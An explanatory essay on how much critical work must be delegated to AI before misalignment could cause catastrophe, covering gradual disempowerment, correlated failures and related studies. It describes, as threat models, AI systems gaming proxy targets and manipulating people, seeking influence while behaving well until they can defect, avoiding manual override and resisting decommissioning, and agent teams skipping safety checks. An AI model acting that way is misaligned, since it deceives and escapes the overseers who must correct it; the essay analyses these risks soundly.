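# How much must be delegated to AI before misalignment could cause catastrophe without superintelligence

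## What the delegation premise claims

The delegation premise is the claim that people will give artificial intelligence (AI) systems enough critical work for misalignment in those systems to cause a catastrophe. Delegation means letting an AI system take decisions or actions that a person or institution used to take, rather than asking it for advice. Misalignment means that a system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Critical work, also called a critical function, is work whose prolonged failure would endanger many lives or a society's ability to govern itself, such as running an electricity grid.

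The delegation premise holds that an AI can do great damage without being superintelligent if people put it in charge of something important, much as a mediocre general can lose an army. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Arguments for catastrophic risk from AI that don't assume superintelligence often depend on this premise. People disagree about how much would have to be delegated and whether that will happen.

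### Two pictures of an AI catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the fear of machines taking control from the novelist Samuel Butler, who raised the possibility in 1863, through the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who began to treat it systematically in 2002. The modern version relies on two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system of any level of intelligence could have any final goal, so great intelligence does not guarantee decent aims. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals lead to similar sub-goals, because staying in operation and acquiring resources help achieve almost any goal. In Bostrom's well-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips might kill people so that they cannot switch it off, or turn their bodies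 into paperclips.

In this older picture, one system suddenly outstrips humanity and seizes power. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who understands an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". This scenario involves little delegation. In the paperclip example, someone gives a machine one harmless job, and the machine obtains everything else through its own ability.

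In the gradual picture, people give more and more work over years to many AI systems of roughly human-level or uneven ability. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sketched it in 2019 in *What failure looks like*. He called the surprise seizure of power a stereotype and offered one slow story and one abrupt story instead. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a later statement of the slow version, cites a forerunner in Bostrom's own 2002 list of existential risks, which includes the slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values.

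Kasirzadeh's own alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is similar. It holds that small AI-driven disruptions weaken a society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. But these disruptions include disinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks, which people can carry out using AI only as a tool. The delegation argument is narrower because it covers only the damage AI systems do through positions that people gave them.

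Those systems don't have to be good at everything, either. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems as "jagged", excellent at some difficult tasks and poor at some simpler ones. This unevenness may not prevent delegation, because an employer judges a system by the work it usually does and may discover a weakness only after giving it the job. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that fairly limited systems can also be hard to control once they run at sufficient scale or contribute to consequential decisions.

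### The argument in five steps

In full, the gradual argument runs as follows.

1. Firms, governments and armed forces deploy capable AI systems widely.
2. Those systems take over critical functions. (This is the delegation premise.)
3. Some of the systems are misaligned.
4. Nobody corrects the misalignment in time.
5. Nobody can reverse the harm.

These steps are similar in form to the premises in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith begins with systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, but the first step above makes a weaker assumption.

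Sienicki and Sienicki rightly insist that each transition in such a chain needs its own argument, since it is easy to count evidence for one link as evidence for the whole. A laboratory experiment in which a model deceives its overseers is evidence about whether systems are misaligned, but it doesn't show whether any grid company would let that model control its switches. Figures on how many firms use AI indicate how widely it has spread, but much of that use may be advice rather than delegated control.

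How a system gained its power also matters. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe loss of control: systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and people must deploy them where they "have or can gain the access and opportunity to cause harm". Delegation falls under the deployment condition, but "or can gain" also covers access that systems obtain without being given it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, includes both possibilities in what it calls a state of vulnerability, in which advanced systems have acquired, or could independently acquire, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it.

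That definition covers both power that people delegate to a system and power that the system takes. This is sensible for planning safeguards, but judging the delegation premise requires separating the two. A system that has to break into a network to open circuit breakers must be much more capable than one that people have authorised to open them.

### Misalignment in a control room

A chokepoint function is a critical function on which many others depend, so authority over it gives influence over them. Running a national electricity grid is one example. Engineers in the control room keep supply and demand balanced from second to second. They order power stations to raise or lower their output, route electricity around failed lines, and choose which districts lose power during a shortage. Water pumps, hospitals, telephone networks and filling stations all need that electricity.

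Suppose the operator gives this work to an AI system and trains it to keep reported outages low. People want electricity, and the target is only a proxy for that. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of mistake goal misspecification. The system might learn to concentrate its power cuts in districts where faulty meters fail to report them. In proxy drift, measured targets slowly diverge from what people want as AI optimises the targets.

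A system can also draw the wrong general lesson from good training data. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A grid system trained on years of mild winters might fail similarly in a severe one.

A more worrying behaviour is influence-seeking, in which a system gains or keeps power because power serves its other goals. The grid system might schedule maintenance so that the manual controls are rarely available, because it scores better when nobody interrupts it.

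Stix and colleagues add that a malfunction could cause a loss of control without any misalignment, and they doubt that anyone could rule out such malfunctions in advance, even if the alignment problem were solved. Better alignment would therefore not by itself make deep delegation safe.

### Delegation depth

Delegation depth is how much authority an AI system has within one function, from advising to acting alone with no practical human override. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have had scales for a very similar concept since the 1970s. Their notion of automation is already close to delegation. *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines the term as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out.

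*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater machines, set out ten levels of control, from fully human to fully computer. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so a machine can be highly automated in one function and much less so in another. Choosing and carrying out actions are the functions that matter for the delegation premise, and five levels are enough.

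| Depth | In the control room |
|---|---|
| Advises | The system forecasts a shortage and suggests starting a gas plant. An engineer decides and gives the order. |
| Acts after approval | The system prepares the order. Nothing happens until an engineer approves it. |
| Acts unless vetoed | The system announces the order and sends it after thirty seconds if no engineer stops it. |
| Acts alone | The system sends the order. Engineers see it in the log and could take back the controls. |
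| Acts alone when nobody could take over | The system sends the order. No engineers remain who could run the grid by hand, or the equipment for doing so is gone. |

Delegation starts when a system does more than give advice. A system's official level of delegation can differ from its actual one. For example, an engineer may have thirty seconds to veto each order a system issues. If forty orders arrive every minute during a storm, the engineer will let nearly all of them through, and the system in effect acts alone.

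The last rung is an addition to the usual scales, which stop at a machine that acts without consulting anyone. It describes the people around the machine, who have lost their fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills, equipment and time they would need to take a function back. This can happen without any change to the software and without anyone deciding on it. Engineers retire, the company stops training successors, and eventually the manual procedure no longer works.

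Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to be wary of measuring delegation on a single scale. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and recommends designs with high levels of both. Protective relays on a power grid fit this description, because they cut off a faulty line in a fraction of a second without human approval, yet engineers choose their settings and can change them. So a machine's speed and independence alone are poor measures of how deeply people have delegated to it, and a better test is whether they could overrule it in practice.

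Depth also has a technical side. Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances, the means a system has of affecting the world, from permissions, its authorisations to use them. In the control room, a data link to the breakers is an affordance and the right to send commands over it is a permission. They recommend limiting both to what the task requires. An operator that installs the link for convenience and leaves the permission for later has already taken one of the two steps in delegating control.

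### Deployment scale

Deployment scale, unlike depth, measures how many functions AI systems perform, in how many places and in how many copies. A chatbot that advises hundreds of millions of people has enormous scale but almost no depth. A system that runs the grid of one small island has great depth if nobody is left who could replace it, even though its scale is tiny. When people cite adoption figures as proof of delegation, those figures usually measure scale.

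Delegating to AI at scale adds a separate danger, correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a model, a flaw, an incentive or a trigger. If forty grid operators install the same model, one cold night could trigger the same flaw in all forty control rooms. Recovery would also be harder, because an operator in trouble normally imports power from its neighbours and couldn't rely on them if they were failing too.

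The delegation premise therefore matters more to the argument than its place in the list suggests. The depth of delegation affects whether anyone can still notice and correct a misaligned system. Fallback capacity, and how many places have lost it at once, affects whether anyone can undo the harm.

### Enough for which catastrophe?

The premise is that people will delegate enough critical work to AI for misalignment to cause a catastrophe. How much is enough depends on the catastrophe, and writers on the subject consider at least three.

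A mass-casualty disaster kills a great many people, but the survivors rebuild, so the deaths are the only irreversible harm. Delegating the control room to AI might be enough to make one possible. If a misaligned system blacked out a large country for weeks in midwinter, and nobody could restart the grid by hand, heating, water, hospitals and food distribution would also fail. This scenario involves delegating one chokepoint function at great depth in one country.

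Disempowerment is the loss of humanity's ability to steer its future, whether or not people survive. The argument that it could happen gradually is usually about permanent disempowerment. Delegating control of a power grid would not be enough, because a government without electricity still has police, courts, soldiers and foreign allies, and would use them to get the grid back. People would have to delegate a large part of what they could use to take back the rest, and even that might not be enough. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On their account, permanent disempowerment also requires human agency to erode and every realistic means of restoring it to disappear. This could happen without a disaster, and people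 could be prosperous throughout.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, the death of every human being, separately because people live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances, and some could adapt even to a severe breakdown. If every electrical grid failed permanently, the result would be horrific, but some farming communities have never had electricity. Anyone who argues that delegation leads to extinction has to explain what would kill those communities too, and control over ordinary services does not explain it.

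Much confusion comes from conflating these outcomes. The usual term, existential catastrophe, covers both extinction and an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential under Ord's definition, which Kasirzadeh adopts. Sienicki and Sienicki add irreversible civilisational collapse, in which some people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. Stix and colleagues grade events by severity and persistence. Their "bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, perhaps only with great effort, while their "strict" loss of control ends in extinction. They leave out disempowerment as too uncertain, so their scale omits the outcome that the gradual argument most naturally leads to.

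### Five views

Views on the premise fall roughly into five groups. Some people expect broad delegation to lead to a slow loss of control, and others expect dependence on AI to end in a sudden failure shared by many systems. A third group thinks handing over a few critical functions would be enough, however little else is delegated. Defenders of the older picture reply that capable AI would take power without being given it, and sceptics expect delegation to stay slow, partial and reversible. These groups disagree largely about facts: how much delegation each kind of failure requires, whether AI could cause a catastrophe without robots or other physical control, whether military automation is the shortest route to one, what earlier automation of critical functions shows, how far delegation has already gone, and whether liability, insurance and regulation will limit it. They also disagree,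 often without noticing, about whether the premise is a forecast that people will delegate this much, a conditional claim about what would follow if they did, or an assumption that most of the argument depends on even though the debate is about misalignment.

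## The view that broad delegation leads to slow loss of control

On this view, people could lose control of their future without any AI system attacking or plotting against them. Each act of delegation would be legal and, taken alone, sensible. A supermarket hands its purchasing to software because it gets better prices, and a ministry hands over benefit claims because this shortens the queue. After enough decisions like these, people would still hold public office and own company shares, but their wishes would have little effect on what happened.

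Christiano explained how slow loss of control could follow from optimising the wrong targets. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, later proposed a reason why institutions have served people and why they might stop.

### Getting what can be measured

Christiano's account of slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice can use trial and error, testing many messages on him and keeping the ones that work, because the result is quick and easy to measure. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is much harder. No quick measurement shows whether she would bring about the society he wants, so someone has to understand the question. Christiano sees the same gap between lowering reported crime and preventing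 crime, and between making someone richer on paper and giving them more real control over resources.

Machine learning uses trial and error on a very large scale to find whatever changes to a program raise its score. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency. A police chief with a target for reducing reported crime already has a reason to discourage reports. But the chief can think of only a limited number of ways to do so, and most require help from officers who may object or talk to a journalist. An AI system could search far more strategies and might not need the officers' help.

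In one of Christiano's examples, a city trains a law enforcement system to reduce complaints and raise the share of residents who say they feel safe. At first the best way to do this may be to catch burglars, but later the system scores better by hiding police failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating residents. Similarly, profit serves as a proxy for a company's value to consumers until manipulating consumers and capturing regulators becomes more profitable. In legislation, the target is for voters to believe that their representatives are solving real problems, and one way to meet it is to weaken voters' ability to see problems. This is the most damaging of his examples, because voters would need that ability to correct the police and the companies.

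People would catch the early failures. The city might notice that complaints are vanishing and start an independent survey of crime victims. Christiano thinks such repairs will work for a while. But the survey is another proxy, and the system will learn to optimise that too. As everything grows more complicated, designing the repairs becomes too hard for people, so they delegate it to AI systems that themselves learn by trial and error to hit a measurable target. Eventually, he argues, millions of optimisers pursuing simple goals would work against any large attempt to fix the problem.

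The argument depends mostly on this step. If overseers can keep up, proxy drift is a familiar nuisance, like schools teaching to the test. Christiano explicitly assumes in his story that intent alignment is unsolved, meaning that nobody has learned to build AI that tries to do what its users want. If it were solved, the city could ask an honest AI auditor how the police system was gaming the survey, and the repairs might keep working indefinitely.

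There would also be no obvious moment to stop in this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper". People would in fact be getting richer for a time, and the forces taking control from them would look much like corporate lobbying. He imagines educated people sincerely disagreeing about whether things were going well, and popular movements that sensed something was wrong but pursued the wrong reforms. A country that slowed its delegation to AI would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

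Life for most people has got much better since the industrial revolution, even though institutions have used more and more numerical targets and pursued them harder. This is a difficulty for the argument. Proxies may drift from what people want less than Christiano fears, or something else may have been limiting the drift.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think that human labour has been holding them in place. They make six claims:

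1. Economies, states and cultures are at present fairly well aligned with people, in that they mostly produce outcomes people want. Nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
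4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and if that becomes irreversible it is an existential catastrophe.

The need for human labour matters most here because it gives people influence without their having to try. Firms need workers, so they pay wages, and workers spend those wages as customers whose tastes other firms have to satisfy. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Rulers have fallen because their troops would not fire on a crowd. Culture has also needed people to pass it on, so ideas that ruined everyone who held them tended not to last.

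A government that had automated its offices and weapons would have less to fear from people refusing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with rentier states, which get their money from sources such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens' work, and are often less responsive to those citizens. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would likewise have little incentive to represent people.

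The comparison supports the argument only in part. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so established institutions can survive some loss of this kind of leverage. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to staff it. No country has run without human labour, so there is no precedent for what would happen to a democracy that did.

People could try to use one institution to defend another, for instance by voting for laws that keep human workers in important jobs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this defense would last. Companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and each success would leave them with more to spend.

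Under the six claims, the economy as a whole could stop serving people even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Better training methods alone would therefore not answer the argument. The argument also extends the term "misalignment" to a society, although in most of this debate it describes an AI system.

### Why anyone would delegate so much

The argument requires delegation across most of the economy and much of government. Kulveit and colleagues name four incentives that could produce it, including competitive pressure. If AI makes faster and better decisions about investment and supply chains, a firm that requires human approval will lose business to one that doesn't. Another incentive is scalability. Training an engineer takes years, but a company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computers it runs on. A third is gaps in governance. Employers must pay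 minimum wages and social security contributions and follow safety rules for their workers, but few equivalent rules apply to software.

The remaining incentive is anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms stop training people for a profession and students stop choosing it because they believe AI will take it over. This leaves fewer competent humans, which strengthens the case for using AI. It should be the most worrying of the four incentives for anyone counting on humans as a fallback, because it can begin before AI is good enough to do the job.

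These incentives explain why firms would delegate tasks, but less well why people would give up the power to take them back. A board that lets software run its supply chain can still cancel the contract. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that gradual scenarios leave out organised resistance and other feedback that would slow the process.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how competition might push delegation past the point where anyone could cancel it. In his scenario, companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that hold back lose ground. Mostly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin trading with one another and eventually need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls this network the Production Web. It sells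 people plentiful goods very cheaply, so courts looking for harm to consumers find none. Even the companies' own board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and cannot stop it. It gradually uses up things that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

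Critch retells the story with software replacing engineers before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep the web's business, and it ends the same way each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. If he is right, fixing or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, because another company would take its place. But his ending requires the web to have its own factories, robots and defences, which is far more than people would have to hand over before losing political influence.

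### Richer but less powerful

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose most of their share of wealth and influence, though their living standards may keep rising. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get what they need, for example because automated firms outbid them for land and energy. If the economy grew a hundredfold while the human share of it fell from nearly all to 5%, people would be about five times richer, but most economic activity would no longer depend on what they wanted.

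Some people would happily accept that bargain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, much as a homeowner can get the house she wants without supervising the bricklayers. But a homeowner can sue if the work is bad, while people with 5% of the economy might stay comfortable only as long as it suited whatever controlled the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people might keep their formal authority after losing any realistic means of regaining their influence.

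The difference between relative and absolute losses also matters for the best-known economic objection to Christiano, which draws on a large literature about principals, who want something done, and the agents they pay to do it. An agent often knows and does things that the principal cannot see, and can use this to collect extra gains, called agency rents. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson argued that Christiano was predicting agency rents so large that hiring better agents would leave people worse off. Hanson knew of nothing in the literature that supported this prediction.

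Hanson expects rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI does twice as much for people, they might lose twice as much to agency problems and still come out well ahead. Economists typically model agents as perfect reasoners, and the rents in their models are still modest. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen who had to choose people to manage the kingdom would do worse, on average, with abler ministers.

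Christiano replies that his story would need only ordinary rents, if AI systems kept collecting them until they had more influence over the future than people did. He compares this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. The loss comes later, from what the agents do with their influence, which models of agency rents don't cover. Hanson's young monarch, for example, might have twenty years of excellent government before discovering that the chief minister commands the army.

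The models also make assumptions that may fail for advanced AI. They usually assume that courts can enforce contracts and that the principal knows which actions the agent could take, and they rarely include a principal who reasons less well than the agent. So the literature is weak evidence that delegation to AI would be safe, and no evidence that rents would grow uncontrollably. Hanson is right that anyone who expects such growth has to argue for it. Competition might keep rents low, because a customer unhappy with one AI system could easily switch to another.

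Low rents would weaken Christiano's argument more than that of Kulveit and colleagues, because AI systems that capture nothing for themselves can still make workers and soldiers unnecessary. The profits would then go to the systems' owners. That would be grim for everyone else, but some humans would remain in charge unless competition also pushed the owners to hand over their own decisions.

### Evidence from conversations with AI

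Researchers can already observe how individuals defer to AI, though they cannot yet observe an economy that runs without people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, supervised the project.

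The study examines what its team calls situational disempowerment, in which a person believes false things, makes value judgements that aren't truly their own, or acts against their own values. The researchers could seldom tell from transcripts what someone's real values were, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated this potential in the rest from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user expressing regret.

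| Type of distortion | A severe case | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs of actual harm, share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many personal decisions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

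Even at these low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's grasp of reality. The potential for distortion was concentrated in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Some people sent romantic messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The counts of actual harm are probably too low, since many people who regret taking advice never go back to tell the chatbot.

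Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, rising sharply around June 2025. The cause is unclear. The rise roughly coincided with new Claude models, but the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed, or users may have grown more willing to confide in an AI.

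The ratings bear more directly on Christiano's argument. Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. Approval was well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that people had acted against their own values. A company that trained its AI to earn immediate approval could therefore be rewarding conversations that some users would later regret. This would be a very small-scale example of the gap Christiano describes between the measured target and what people want.

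A further test was more reassuring. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers and had a preference model, which scores answers during training, pick the best of up to 32 candidates. Picking from more candidates didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. Christiano's argument requires the training target to amplify the problem, but in this test it neither amplified nor corrected the problem.

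The study reveals much less about whole societies. It covers one company's chatbot, examines each conversation in isolation, and relies on classifiers that sometimes make mistakes. Most of what it measures is also shallow delegation, because the user still decides whether to send the message. The link between individuals and institutions is also weak. Thousands of people could believe strange things with a chatbot's encouragement while parliaments and firms stayed under human control, and a government could stop needing its citizens even if they were all well informed and true to their own values. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

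Before AI replaces people outright, teams of humans and AI will probably compete with humans working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, and their human members have been deferring to the AI on questions of value, important work could drift from human values while people still appear to be doing it. Testing this would require studying workplaces, and personal chats are a poor substitute. For society as a whole, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of economic output, separate from the shares that go to workers and to owners of capital. If AI's share rose while governments became less responsive to their citizens, that would be much stronger evidence for a slow loss of control than anything found in personal chats.

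## The view that dependence ends in a sudden, shared failure

A slow loss of control would give people time to debate whether anything is wrong. On another view, years of delegation would produce a society that works well on ordinary days but can't function without its AI systems. Many of those systems would then fail at once, abruptly ending the time for debate.

The best-known version of this view is the second half of *What failure looks like*, which Christiano calls "going out with a bang". He suggests it could follow his slower scenario, in which proxies gradually diverge from what people want.

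### How useful systems could turn

Suppose machine learning, through trial and error, finds a policy (a way of turning observations into actions) that aims at influence and models the world well enough to predict that high-scoring systems get deployed. This policy will score well, because doing its job properly is a good way to be given a larger role. The score therefore can't distinguish it from a policy that aims only to do the job.

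Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He worries because many different goals make influence worth having, while few goals match what developers intend. He is partly reassured because training changes systems a little at a time, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals while it is still too crude to fake them. Overall, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

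Such a system would behave well for as long as doing so helped it gain influence. In the grid control room, it would keep the power on for years, because an operator who trusts it will give it more to run. Testing might not expose it, since an operator who gives more control to systems that seem well behaved rewards them for seeming so. Anyone policing these systems needs some advantage over them in understanding. Once AI reasons better than people do, the policing has to be automated as well, and the automated police could also seek influence.

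In Christiano's account, society eventually reaches a point where it could not recover from a correlated automation failure. This point may pass without any visible event, perhaps when the last engineers who could run the grid by hand retire, but it changes the systems' incentives. Earlier, people would have replaced a system that misbehaved, so good behaviour was the best way for it to keep its influence. Now nobody could replace all the systems together, and some of them might gain more from a catastrophe than from continuing to serve human institutions. Christiano defines the danger point by what people could recover from, so fallback capacity matters more to his argument than the share of work that AI does.

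He expects the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. The shock would also start a cascade of failures. A few automated systems would malfunction and make the disturbance larger, pushing other systems into conditions unlike anything in their training, and those would fail too. Frightened people would then make further mistakes.

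A cascade like this can happen without influence-seeking. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in complex, tightly coupled systems can combine into a catastrophe even when every part seems to work as intended. People normally clear up after an accident and rebuild, but in Christiano's version they would face powerful systems that they probably couldn't get rid of.

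In the discussion under the post, one reader objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have reason to police one another. The reader compared them to the world's leaders, who could all launch coups on the same day, which nobody could easily undo, but who would need to coordinate first. Another reader replied that many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century without much coordination, and that AI systems might act because they expected people to take away their influence later. The objection is good against a mix of systems with different goals, but weaker against thousands of copies of one model, which might share a goal and might each predict what the others would do. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid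 catastrophe.

### Why small failures may not be a warning

Christiano expects some smaller disasters first. An automated company might disappear with its customers' money, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources when officials try to decommission it. People would broadly understand the problem but struggle to judge how large the danger was, and reducing it could be expensive, so they might do little until they had a clear warning. If they were good at catching small failures early, they might never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning.

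Catching small failures could even make things worse. People catch the influence-seekers that move too early, so the ones still in service would tend to be more patient. Operators would also see fewer incidents and delegate more.

The problem with this reasoning is that a long record of good service can't confirm or refute it, since a safe system and one approaching collapse could both produce that record. Drills could settle part of the question. A grid operator that ran its network by hand for one weekend a year would learn whether it still could, which ten years of smooth automated service would not show.

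Christiano also describes a version without physical destruction. As police forces, bureaucracies and armies become more automated, leaders depend on a complicated chain of systems to carry out their decisions. One day military leaders give an order and find that it is ignored. They panic and order a strong response, but that order has to pass through the same systems. This version requires the institutions that use force to delegate very heavily to AI, whereas the cascade could start among power companies, banks and hauliers.

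### Harms that wear down resilience

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is most useful for showing how society's ability to recover can weaken over time. In her illustrative scenario, by 2040 AI has filled public life with convincing fakes, helped criminals break into household devices, spread surveillance, and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this would end civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets that were already unstable collapse, and people who no longer trust official information riot. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

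The damage in this scenario adds up because each disruption leaves less capacity to correct the next, even though no system reaches into everything, as a superintelligence would under the decisive hypothesis. So an amount of delegation that a country could survive in a calm decade might be too much in a decade with more disruptions.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but those economies recovered. Jedlička's complaint that gradual scenarios leave out resistance also applies here. In Christiano's scenario, hostile systems are still running after the collapse, which would explain why nobody rebuilds. Without a similar obstacle,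 it is hard to see why the collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario should be permanent.

### Why AI systems might fail together

Human operators tend to fail for different reasons, such as being tired or never having learned the procedure. Copies of an AI model have the same weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour), so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. The copies may also receive a faulty update at about the same time, and an attacker who finds a way to trick one can try it on all of them.

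Using models from several companies protects against shared failure less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

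Random choice is a low bar for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and human students would fall for the same ones. More accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so they could fail together less often even as their remaining mistakes grow more alike.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. That range comes from older research on other questions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

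Consulting more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. But a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On questions that several models got wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

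This matters for oversight because companies use some models to check the work of others. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, since a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with under 1% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but anyone the models misjudged would have had little chance of an interview at another firm.

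This evidence counts against assuming that different brands of AI will fail independently. But it all comes from answers to questions and ratings of CVs, so the figures don't measure failure rates in control rooms.

### When every agent leaves the checking to another

A team of AI agents can also be less safe than one agent because of how it divides the work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked both a single agent and a team of nine, all running on the same model, to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

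With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for the two least affected.

In the teams, a manager split the job into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. Transcripts showed that teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to attempt a fix when they did notice. These three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in social psychology that bystanders are less likely to help when others are present.

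In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Missing checks explained the difference less clearly than in the first task. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on a different job.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. All the models were versions of Claude and the projects were small. Still, the remedy is fairly simple, which is a reason to doubt that larger deployments of AI must become steadily more fragile, though someone has to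 think of applying it.

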